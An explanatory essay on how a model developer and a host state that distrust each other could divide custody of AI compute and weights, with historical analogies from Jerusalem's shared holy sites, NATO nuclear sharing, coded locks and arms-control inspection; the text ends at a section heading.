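# Divided custody and conditional access: how parties that distrust each other can share AI compute and models

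## What does it mean to divide custody from access?

In divided custody, one party physically holds a valued asset while another has the right to use it, inspect it or block its use under agreed conditions. Rival churches share holy sites this way, and some nuclear weapons have needed the consent of two governments, each with its own key. This matters for AI because the company that builds a model and the state with the land and electricity to house it are often different parties, and neither may trust the other.

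Suppose company A has trained a model and state B owns a large data centre. They agree that A will install the model there, serve its customers in the region from B's machines, and reserve part of the capacity for B's ministries. B is the *custodian*, the party that physically holds and operates the asset. A is the *access-holder*, a party that may use, inspect or authorise the use of an asset it does not hold. A has *conditional access*, which B can refuse or withdraw whenever A does not meet the stated conditions. A fears that B will copy the model, and B fears that A will one day switch it off.

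### What B actually holds

B holds a building full of specialised chips and, on its disks, a file containing the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain. In *training*, a program shows the model vast numbers of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. *Inference* means using the finished model. For example, a ministry official types a question, and the chips work out an answer from the question and the weights. Training and inference both need *compute*, meaning the chips and the data centres that house them. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes as performing many calculations at the same time. The glossary was written for the US Congress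 by USCC, its commission on economic and security relations with China.

The heaviest phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. But copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a readable copy can run the model.

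Encryption gives A some protection, because nobody can read an encrypted file without its *decryption key*, a short secret string of digits. If A sends the weights encrypted and keeps the key, B has the file but cannot use it. The weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because the chips ordinarily have to work on readable weights. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on running AI across many owners' machines, makes the same point about hospital records: an institution's own administrators may be able to read what its GPUs process, and encrypting data on the way to someone else's machine does not necessarily keep it confidential there. Confidential computing is meant to keep data confidential during use by processing it in a protected part of the chip.

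B can protect itself with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does and doesn't reveal its contents. Suppose B's experts have tested and approved the installed version of the model, and A has given them the hash of the encrypted file. B can later hash the file on its disks and compare the two. A hash handed over in advance is a *commitment*, because A can no longer swap the file unnoticed. The hash is not evidence that the model is safe, and A cannot use it to find out whether a second copy exists elsewhere.

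### Five rights that ownership bundles together

The owner of a car can keep it, drive it, decide who else may drive it, look under the bonnet and take it back from a borrower. Ownership can be described as a bundle of such rights, a view for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) cites Honoré's 1961 work. People can separate these rights from one another.

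*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) gives one of the clearest breakdowns of property rights, using fisheries as its example. It separates five rights: to enter a fishery, to take fish, to manage the fishing, to decide who else may enter, and to sell or lease either of those last two rights. Its central distinction is between exercising a right and setting the terms on which people exercise it. Alaska's salmon fishers, for example, could sell their permits, but the legislature wrote the rules and a commission fixed the number of permits. A shared data centre needs a slightly different list of rights.

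| Right | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|
| To possess | B holds the building, the chips and the stored copy of the weights |
| To use | A serves its customers; B's ministries use their reserved share |
| To authorise or veto use | A holds the decryption key; B approves each new version of the model |
| To inspect | A may check machines and logs; B may test the model |
| To withdraw | A may end the licence and B the lease, each on agreed notice |

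Some theorists treat the right to exclude others as the core of ownership. By that test, the working model has two owners or none, because each party can exclude the other: B can lock the gate and A can withhold the key. More than two parties may be involved. In TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer*, Cathal McCarthy, an executive at the software firm Kore.ai, lists five control points: where the data is stored, where inference runs, where the weights are, who holds the keys and who operates the surrounding systems. A different party in a different country may control each one.

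The right to authorise use can also be weaker than a veto. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined's reply to a US government consultation, describes a company that shares control of its model with a national regulator and an ethics committee. The model can be used if any two of the three approve. No party has a veto, because the other two can outvote it. A party that insists on unanimity to protect itself has to accept that the others can block use as well.

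All of these rights need backing. A factory owner can call the police if workers occupy the factory, but A has nobody comparable to call if B's soldiers occupy the data centre, because B is the state. How much A's rights are worth in practice therefore depends on what reasons B has to respect them, other than its own courts.

### Why not buy, split or do without?

B could try to buy the weights outright, but A would then lose control over how B used them. A could instead buy the site, but it would remain in B's territory, and B's laws would still affect what rights A had as its owner.

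Partition suits assets whose parts are useful separately. Neither side can run a model with only half of its weights. A data centre is easier to divide, rack by rack, but neither half can do a job that needs all the chips at once, and B still controls the power supply to both.

B can do without A by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. That lead is much of what B gains by dealing with A, so it also limits the conditions B will accept. Full self-reliance is harder, and most government-backed AI projects still depended on at least one foreign technology partner, according to a review of 184 of them by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited by an executive of the storage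 company NetApp in TechRadar's *Sovereign AI*.

### What each side fears

A's worst case is that someone steals a copy of the model. The thief could remove the safeguards and run the model without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain A. A also has to worry that B's technicians will read customers' questions, tamper with the model or use it for a purpose the terms forbid.

Even permitted use can let a user copy some of a model's abilities. The user can send the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. USCC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, but B could make one just by using the model as permitted, without having the file.

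B's first fear is dependence on outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *How to Create a Path to Real AI Sovereignty* describes an organisation that runs a vendor's closed model entirely on domestic machines. The vendor can still terminate the licence, and the organisation must then stop using the model and delete it. *DICOMPUTE* adds that an organisation with local hardware can still depend on outsiders for remote login services, software updates and custody of encryption keys.

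B also worries about A's inspectors, who may see military secrets or citizens' data when they check what the chips are doing. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore limit the inspecting body to the information it needs for verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that unrestrained verification could compromise secrets and centralise power. If a checking device can also enforce the rules, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

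A remedy for one side's fear can make the other's worse. The key that protects A against copying also lets A cut off B's ministries, and closer inspection reassures A but leaves B with less secrecy. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call the underlying problem the assurance dilemma, in which two adversaries may benefit from an agreement but neither knows whether the other will keep it.

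### Land, warheads, chips and weights

Land cannot be carried away, so if a custodian bars the gate to a shrine, a later settlement can restore access. An easement is an old legal device for sharing land. It gives one person a limited right over another's property. A right of way, for example, lets a landowner cross a neighbour's plot and continues to bind whoever acquires that plot later.

Nuclear warheads can be moved, but inspectors can still count them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, for example, and weapons require much higher enrichment than power stations do.

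Chips share some of this convenience. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a 2024 description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Yet a custodian can divert a chip by shipping it elsewhere, or by leaving it in the rack and letting a forbidden user work on it over the network. In July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the developer of Kimi, a Chinese model, had almost certainly trained it on Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand, according to the newsletter Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Counting the chips at their authorised site could expose smuggling but would miss remote use.

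Weights are even harder to guard. A thief can copy them and leave the original unchanged, so neither an inventory nor a hash check would reveal the theft. If B returns a disk of weights, A can't be sure that B hasn't kept another copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but some thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

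### Breaches that show and breaches that do not

Some breaches can be detected without an inspector. If B closes the gate, A's engineers know at once. If B cuts the power, A's customers lose their service, and if A revokes the key, B's ministries lose theirs. The injured party still needs a way to respond, and it may have little time. In a *breakout*, one side openly abandons the terms and seizes or uses the asset before others can act.

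Copying, secret use and a concealed function that A slips into a software update are all hidden breaches. As Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, computations leave no physical traces, so a chip looks the same after forbidden work as it did before. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two jobs. A *verifier*, the party or agent that checks whether the custodian keeps the terms, has to confirm that declared uses of compute were what the custodian said they were, and that there were no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

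The second job is especially demanding for inference, because one copy of the model outside the monitored sites would defeat the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a verifier would have to monitor every instance, and proposes confining the weights to a few sites with very strong, verifiable security.

Some breaches fall between the two kinds. If B reduced the power supply and blamed a heatwave, A would notice the slowdown immediately but not know whether B intended it. Inspection rights can also expose a hidden breach, because B must either admit the inspector and risk discovery or openly refuse. Baker and colleagues observe that a party in breach may refuse to cooperate, and that others could presume a violation from the refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

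### The main forms

A and B can divide the five rights in several ways, and can use more than one at once. One way is a veto by key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can use the model outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants a key. The paper concedes that this does not prevent misuse inside those environments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys two variants. In one, chips slow down or stop unless an authority renews their licence. In the other, a training run starts only after every required party has approved it with a cryptographic signature.

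Under joint possession, no complete copy exists. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant processes only part of a model, and parts collected at different times do not fit together.

| Form | How it divides the rights | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by key | The custodian needs the access-holder's key or signature before use | Misuse after approval |
| Inspection right | The custodian holds and runs the asset; the access-holder may check | Anything the inspectors miss |
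| Neutral custodian | A third party holds the asset for both sides on agreed terms | The third party's honesty and security |
| Joint possession | Each party holds a part that does not work alone | Collusion, or one party's refusal to take part |

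## How is control of Jerusalem's holy sites divided, and how well has it held?

Six Christian communities share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem under rules that date from Ottoman times, and that arrangement is largely intact. At the nearby Temple Mount, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, a Jordanian-backed Muslim trust has run the compound since 1967 while Israeli police have controlled its gates. Both sides have changed the terms of this arrangement piece by piece. The ban on Jewish prayer was long the most stable term, but by 2026 the police were no longer consistently enforcing it.

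### Six communities and a Muslim doorkeeper

The Church of the Holy Sepulchre stands on the traditional site of Jesus's crucifixion and burial. The Greek Orthodox hold the largest share, including the central nave. The Catholics, represented by Franciscan friars, and the Armenians have their own chapels, and both share the shrine over the tomb with the Greek Orthodox. The Copts have a small chapel at the back of the shrine, the Syriac Orthodox worship in another chapel, and Ethiopian monks live on the roof. A timetable sets who may hold a service or procession in the shared spaces, and when.

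Two Muslim families, rather than any of the six, control the main door. The Joudehs keep the key, and the Nuseibehs open the door. The doorkeeper needs a ladder to reach the upper lock, and clergy who have spent the night inside pass one out through a hatch. The families are neutral custodians of the door and have no say over worship.

For centuries the Catholics and the Greek Orthodox took parts of the church from each other, as each won favourable decrees from the Ottoman sultan. In 1757 Sultan Osman III fixed a division of the main Christian sites. A century later France pressed for changes in the Catholics' favour and Russia backed the Orthodox. Their quarrel helped cause the Crimean War. Sultan Abdülmecid confirmed the division in decrees of 1852 and 1853, under which nobody could change anything without the consent of all six communities. The European powers recognised this arrangement,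 now called the Status Quo, in the Treaty of Paris of 1856.

A wooden ladder has stood under a window above the entrance to the Church of the Holy Sepulchre since at least 1728. It has no use, but nobody may move it unless all six communities that share the church agree. The rule covers even small things because a small change can become evidence of ownership. Archer Cust, a British official who wrote the standard summary of the rules in 1929, recorded that a community that repaired a roof or a floor was asserting exclusive possession of it. A total freeze spares the communities from arguing over which changes are harmless, and rival clergy are in the building day and night to notice any change.

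But witnesses cannot reverse a seizure. Copts and Ethiopians both claim Deir es-Sultan, a small monastery on the church's roof. At Easter in 1970, while the Coptic monks were praying in the church below, the Ethiopians changed the locks on its chapels. Israel's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the keys should go back to the Copts, but it gave the government time to settle ownership first. The government appointed a committee, and the Ethiopians kept the keys. The Copts then posted a monk on the roof to maintain their claim. In the summer of 2002, he moved his chair into the shade. The Ethiopians took this for an encroachment, and the fight that followed put eleven people in hospital.

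The freeze has other drawbacks. Nahshon Perez points out in RUSI's *Governing the Sacred* that a status quo may be unfair, because it can preserve the balance of power on the day it began. The freeze also delays repairs. British engineers strapped iron girders around the shrine over the tomb in 1947 to hold it up. The three communities that share the shrine agreed on a full restoration only in 2016, after the police had briefly closed it as unsafe.

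### The understanding of 1967

The Temple Mount, a walled compound of about 14 hectares, is the holiest site in Judaism because two ancient temples stood there. It is also the third-holiest site in Islam and contains the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock. Israel captured it from Jordan in June 1967. Within hours the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, ordered his soldiers to lower the Israeli flag and leave the compound.

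The Israeli journalist Nadav Shragai sets out Dayan's terms in *The “Status Quo” on the Temple Mount* (2014), published by the Jerusalem think tank JCFA. The Islamic Waqf, a religious endowment under a Jordanian ministry, would keep managing the site, and Israel would provide security and apply its law there. Jews could visit but not pray, and would worship at the Western Wall below. Dayan hoped this would keep a conflict over territory from becoming one between religions.

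The Waqf is the custodian, but Israeli police control the gates and can stop Waqf employees from coming to work. Jordan funds the Waqf with about $20 million a year, according to Último Segundo's *Os riscos de uma tomada do Monte do Templo por Israel* (2026).

Nobody wrote the terms down, according to a former Jerusalem police commander cited in *The Eroding Status-Quo* (Reiter, 2017). An attorney general later considered drafting a text but did not. Police officers and Waqf officials worked out the details in regular meetings, or tacitly, when one side acted and the other did not object. The vagueness let Israel's government claim that it was exercising sovereignty over the Mount, while Jordanians and Palestinians could regard the site as temporarily captive. A written agreement would have made both positions harder to maintain.

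An early quarrel over entrance fees ended the same way. The Waqf began charging non-Muslim visitors in June 1967, although Israeli law guaranteed free access to holy places. The police took the keys to one entrance, the Mughrabi Gate, and let Jews in without paying. The Waqf then moved its ticket desk inside the compound and charged for the mosques and the museum, so neither side had to give up its principle.

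Reiter judges that the understanding worked until 1996. Each side could hurt the other, because the police could halt the Waqf's building and repairs, and the Waqf could stand aside while young Muslims rioted. It also helped that few Jews asked to pray on the Mount, since the Chief Rabbinate held that religious law forbade them even to enter. The Supreme Court later ruled that Jews had a right to pray there, but that the police could prevent it where serious harm to public order was nearly certain.

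Israel and Jordan put part of the arrangement into writing in their 1994 peace treaty. In Article 9, Israel "respects the present special role of the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan" at Jerusalem's Muslim shrines and promises to give Jordan's historic role "high priority" in permanent-status negotiations. The clause does not define the role or mention prayer, visiting hours or the number of guards.

Israel and Jordan can therefore both claim to be honouring the arrangement. JNS's *Jordanian foreign minister challenges Israeli sovereignty on Temple Mount*, published during Joe Biden's presidency, reports one exchange between them. Jordan's minister, Ayman Safadi, said that Israel had no sovereignty over the mosque and that the Waqf had full authority to manage the compound. The Israeli prime minister's office said that Israel had refused Jordan's request for about 50 more Waqf guards, and that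 Israel itself would take all decisions about the Mount.

### Erosion by small steps

Two events openly broke the understanding. In 1996 Israel opened a new exit from a tourist tunnel beside the compound, and in 2000 the opposition politician Ariel Sharon made a protest visit to the Mount. Violence followed both events. After Sharon's visit, non-Muslims could not enter for nearly three years, until Israel reopened the site to them in August 2003 without the Waqf's agreement.

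Both sides also made smaller changes. In October 1990 Israeli police killed seventeen Muslims in a clash at the compound, and the Waqf responded by closing the gates to visitors earlier in the day. Israel never forced it to restore the old hours. In the late 1990s Muslims turned the underground halls known as Solomon's Stables into a mosque, and trucks removed the excavated earth by night, along with any antiquities in it. According to JCFA, the Israeli government accepted the work afterwards because it feared that firmer action would set off violence.

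Israeli police used to admit no more than five religious Jews at a time. They raised the limit to ten in 2003, twenty in 2010 and fifty in 2011. Jews and tourists could visit for four hours a day in 2014. By the first half of 2026 they could visit for six and a half, according to *57 years after arson at Al-Aqsa* (2026), a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu.

None of this was secret. Waqf guards and police officers watch every group of visitors, so each side usually knows what the other has done. But Jordan's penalties are too heavy for small offences. In 2014, after months of clashes, it recalled its ambassador and spoke of reconsidering the peace treaty, but it can hardly do that over ten more visitors or another half-hour of visiting time. Once a step goes unpunished, it becomes part of the practice against which people judge the next one. At the Holy Sepulchre, by contrast,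 the established practice is known in detail, down to the position of a chair.

Unwritten terms also make defensive moves look like attacks. Crisis Group's *Jerusalem's crumbling status quo* (2015) describes how Palestinians threw stones and firecrackers to keep religious Jews out of the mosque compound during the autumn holidays that year. The authorities then resumed restricting Muslim entry by age and sex. Palestinians saw these restrictions as a step towards dividing the compound, which the stone-throwers had already feared.

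### Who has departed from the terms?

Jordan and the Waqf accuse Israel. Shragai and other Israeli critics accuse the Muslim side, and blame their own governments for giving way.

| Matter | Earlier practice | Jordan's or the Waqf's complaint | Israeli critics' complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | The Waqf runs the compound | Israel obstructs the Waqf's staff | Jordan has gained a veto over works outside the compound |
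| Visits | Non-Muslims visit at agreed hours | Since 2003 Israel has admitted Jewish visitors without the Waqf's consent | Jews can no longer visit on Saturdays or enter the mosques |
| Prayer | Muslims pray; Jews do not | Police let Jews pray openly | Muslims have turned more halls and open ground into places of prayer |
| Flags | Nobody may raise one | Visitors have raised Israeli flags | Demonstrators have raised Hamas flags |

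The Israeli critics had a good case in 2014, when Muslim prayer areas had grown and police often kept Jewish visitors out. The ban on Jewish prayer still held then, and *Protecting the Status of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem for All* (Shragai, 2016) called it the "most stable element" of the original arrangement. That ban has since broken down. On 3 January 2023 Itamar Ben Gvir, the far-right minister newly in charge of the police, visited the Mount (Krause, *How Israel's New Government Will Challenge the Status Quo in Jerusalem*). In January 2026 the police openly let Jewish visitors bring in prayer sheets for the first time, the Times of Israel reported. Anadolu describes group prayer, prostration and dancing in the courtyards over the following months.

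Muslim access shrank over the same period. Observers in Jerusalem told Último Segundo the number of Muslim worshippers had halved in 2025, and residents said dozens of mosque employees could not enter in 2026. After the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Israel closed the mosque to Muslim worshippers for 40 days, the longest closure since 1967. On 23 July, the fast day that mourns the two temples, the Palestinian Jerusalem Governorate counted 4,248 Jewish visitors. Ben Gvir also visited for the fast, which Jordan took as an attack on its treaty role, according to The Week's *Ben-Gvir’s Al-Aqsa visit* (2026).

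Jordan called an emergency meeting in Amman on 5 August. Ministers from ten Arab League states and from Indonesia, Pakistan, Turkey and Malaysia warned of a religious conflict that could spread far beyond the region. Jordan also feared more Jewish prayer during the September holidays, according to Ynet's *Jordan accuses Israel of Temple Mount changes as Arab, Muslim ministers gather* (2026). The Arab governments' larger charge, reported in Arab News' *Continued violations of Al-Aqsa status quo could lead to ‘catastrophic situation’*, is that Israel intends to give Jews and Muslims separate hours or areas at the site.

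Israel's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and said that Jerusalem had never been so open to worshippers of all religions. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, maintains that the status quo is unchanged, but this is hard to reconcile with what his police allow. The entry counts come from a Palestinian body that has a side in the dispute, but the evidence on prayer does not depend on those counts. Washington Examiner's *The Temple Mount post-Oct. 7*, an American account that draws on Jewish visitors' experiences, also finds that the status quo has become more a slogan than a consistent policy.

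### Why is sacred space so hard to divide?

The political scientist Ron Hassner argues that believers see a sacred place as a single whole with fixed boundaries and no substitute. Half of it is not worth half as much to them, and no payment makes up for losing it. He concludes that negotiation and compromise cannot settle conflict over such places. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, disputes this for whole territories, because believers can redraw their borders in their minds, but accepts that shrines are generally indivisible. Stacie Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), puts more weight on bargaining, arguing that the way leaders justify a claim can lock them into positions that make a territory look indivisible.

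Hayden (2018) replies to Hassner in *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, arguing that rival religions have shared shrines in India, the Balkans and elsewhere for long periods, though rarely as equals. Sharing tends to be calmest when one community clearly dominates or an outside power rules both, and most violent while the communities are still competing for dominance.

Hayden's account fits the difference between the two Jerusalem sites. The Christian communities have lived under Ottoman, British, Jordanian and Israeli rule, and none of those governments wanted the church for itself. At the Temple Mount, the state that polices the gates is also a party to the dispute. State B in the earlier example is also a party, since it has its own use for the data centre it hosts. But Hassner's reasons for pessimism apply less to compute, because a company that loses access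 to one data centre can pay to rent or build another.

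## How did nuclear powers share weapons and allow inspections without trust?

Since the 1950s the United States has kept nuclear weapons on the soil of allies whose own crews would deliver some of them. At first, the only safeguard against an ally taking those weapons was often an American serviceman with a key or a rifle. In 1962 the United States began fitting them with coded locks, which keep working even if an ally overruns the base. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, also let inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile plants. They never managed to arrange similar inspections for warheads, partly because they could not build an instrument that both trusted to examine a secret object.

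### Two keys to one missile

In February 1958 the United States agreed to station Thor missiles in Britain. There were eventually 60, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Britain owned and manned the missiles, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, and a small American force had custody of the warheads. The two governments had to decide jointly on any launch. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how orders went down separate British and American chains of command to the launch site, where a Royal Air Force officer turned one key to start the launch and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead.

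Under the first plan, the Americans would have stored the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given them real control over the weapon. But bringing the warheads from the air base at Lakenheath and preparing the missiles would have taken 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A Thor with its warhead already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes, and in May 1960 the two sides agreed to keep the warheads fitted. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, was warned that this called American custody into question, because if having one of the firing keys counted as "exclusive custody", the British could claim it too.

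A key of this kind closes a circuit, so anyone who can reach the circuit may find another way to close it. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers corrected the fault on all the missiles, but another launch officer remembered looking for ways round the dual key as "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in a launch. The keys formally gave each government the same veto, but the British had the missile, the crew and the base.

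The veto also applied only to launching the missiles, not to preparing them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of RAF Bomber Command readied 59 of the 60 Thors to fire within 15 minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans.

### Coded locks

Elsewhere in Europe, the Americans sometimes lacked even a key. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) reports a congressional committee's 1960 finding that some allies could launch the weapons on their own. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, quotes an account of American visitors to runways in Germany and Turkey. They saw a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with ready-to-use nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said that if the pilot suddenly took off,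 he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to lock them. The National Security Archive's documents on the decision mention the fear of "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". In June 1962 Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which ordered a *permissive action link* (PAL) for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including the weapons of American units. A PAL is a lock on or inside the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code.

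Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million. He listed four things a PAL might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, and make a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged person and would deter disobedient troops. They could not fully protect against seizure until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

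The main change was to move the veto from the guard beside the weapon to whoever held the number needed to unlock it, who had to be somewhere else. Captors could take a key from a guard, but they could not force him to reveal a number he did not know. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could, if necessary, give the number to the American officer beside the weapon, which would restore both the readiness and the control of the old arrangement.

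Later designers came much closer to protecting weapons against seizure. They buried the lock deep inside the weapon, lengthened the code to as many as twelve digits and had the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Other mechanisms can wreck vital parts without a nuclear explosion. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the designers assumed a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. But the armed forces were slow to install the better locks, and twenty years after the first PALs, about half the American warheads in Europe still had locks with four-digit codes.

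Kristensen and colleagues repeat a well-known story that the PAL code was eight zeros until 1977. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that this confuses PALs with separate "use control systems". The zeros seem to have belonged to Minuteman missiles in the United States, whose commanders did not want a code to delay a launch. The story is therefore poor evidence about the weapons in Europe, but it shows how the people who operate a lock can defeat it.

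### NATO's bombs today

The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe in 1971. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2026 that 100 to 120 remained, all of them air-dropped B61 bombs. It counted six or seven bases in five or six countries, because nobody outside government knows whether the bombs have returned to Britain. Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for 2023 show how the other six bases differ.

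| Base | Estimated bombs, 2023 | Who would fly them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian crews |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German crews |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch crews |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian crews |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American crews based there |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American crews, who would have to fly in |

Lakenheath is the uncertain base. Press reports say two American transport aircraft delivered nuclear bombs there in July 2025. McDowall and Kristensen (2026) question this in *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North*, because builders are still putting up the security fence around the base's 22 shelters and were not due to finish until October 2029. The US Air Force said in its budget papers that the base lacked the protection such weapons need. Britain is also buying 12 F-35A aircraft to join the nuclear mission, and NATO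 was considering further deployments in July 2026, according to Towfigh Nia (2026) in *NATO aims to expand nuclear deterrence in Europe amid Russian threats*.

At each site, the US Air Force keeps and maintains the bombs in vaults under the aircraft shelters, while the host country guards the perimeter and controls access, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Each depends on the other. In 2008 an American review found that most of the sites needed more resources to meet US security standards, and the United States could do little except pay for improvements and press the hosts to act. Turkey did not have the codes for the bombs, but after the attempted coup there in 2016, in which the commander of Incirlik air base was reportedly involved, the Turkish authorities cut off the base's electricity. The bombs' storage site ran on back-up power for five days.

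Chatham House calls the arrangement a dual-key system, although the host has no lock of its own on the bomb and controls only its aircraft, pilots and runway. Under NATO's published rule, a nuclear mission needs approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Majnemer argues in *A Nuclear Veto?* that most allies could do little to stop the United States from acting alone. A host can order its own crews not to fly, but the Americans could send their own aircraft or fly the bombs out. To stop that, the host would have to close its airspace or obstruct American forces on the base.

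During the Cold War, some countries that hosted American nuclear weapons obtained written promises of a say in their use. Italy's 1962 agreement required both governments to consent before anyone used the weapons. Canada had a similar promise, but a later exchange of notes let the commander of North American air defence bypass Canada's consent in an emergency. Washington disliked firm vetoes because an enemy may not fear a weapon that needs many governments' approval. That objection is weaker for a data centre, which does not have to deter anyone, but a veto that takes days to settle would still ruin a service that customers use every minute.

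A PAL does nothing after the Americans have entered the code and released the bomb. Chatham House notes that an allied pilot then has full control of the bomb until delivery.

### Watching the factory gate

Enemies had no shared bases or allied pilots to rely on. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to assemble the longer-range SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in closed canisters, so satellites could not reliably tell them apart.

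From July 1988, up to thirty American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk to monitor what left the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. This method is called *portal monitoring*. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and measure vehicles at the exit, but they did not enter the production halls. They had no right to search vehicles too small to hold a banned missile or its largest stage. At Votkinsk they could X-ray missiles in their canisters and look inside up to eight canisters a year.

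Even this limited access led to a dispute over how the X-ray machine should operate, and in March 1990 the plant shipped several missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. The governments soon settled the procedure, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk, later under a different treaty, until December 2009. The host had accepted the inspectors because it could decide in advance what they would see, and the inspectors were satisfied because a missile stage is too big to leave unnoticed by any other route.

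### An instrument that shows only yes or no

Warheads are smaller than missiles and more secret. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon by measuring its radiation, since each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own energies. But the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. An *information barrier* is meant to let the inspector confirm the plutonium without seeing those details. It encloses the detector and a small computer in a shielded case. The computer checks the measurement against agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which is typical of weapons. It then lights a green or red lamp to show the result and erases the measurement.

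The host, who is the custodian here, fears that the instrument will leak secrets. The inspector, who is the verifier, fears that it will give false readings, for example by showing green whenever the host's technicians send it a hidden signal. Each wants to be the last to examine it in private before it is used, but only one can be. The inspector also can't take it home to check afterwards, because the host won't release a machine that has measured something secret.

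A plan from Jimmy Carter's presidency shows that the fear of leaks was reasonable. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the United States proposed to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report only whether a missile was there, to prove that there were no more than 100. The sensor would add a digital signature to each report, a string of digits proving that the report was genuine.

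Some signature methods use a fresh random number each time, and any number gives a valid signature. A dishonest sensor could try different numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature encoded the number of its silo. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, and about a thousand attempts would usually be enough. The Americans would see a valid signature on a one-bit report, while Moscow learned which silos were full. A signature method that uses no random number would prevent this, but the designers would first have to anticipate the trick.

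Engineers addressed the opposite fear, that readings would be false, when they designed earthquake sensors to detect forbidden nuclear tests. Both sides would seal the sensor at the monitored side's test site, and it would create its signing key only after it was sealed. Neither side would know the key, so neither could dismiss an awkward reading by claiming that a defector had forged it. To guard against hidden functions, one side would build several sensors and the other would dismantle a sample. If the builder tampered with one of ten sensors, and the other side picked one at random to use and dismantled the rest, the tampered sensor would have a nine-in-ten chance of being dismantled. The inspectors would then discover the tampering if they were able to recognise it.

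### Why the trusted instrument never went into service

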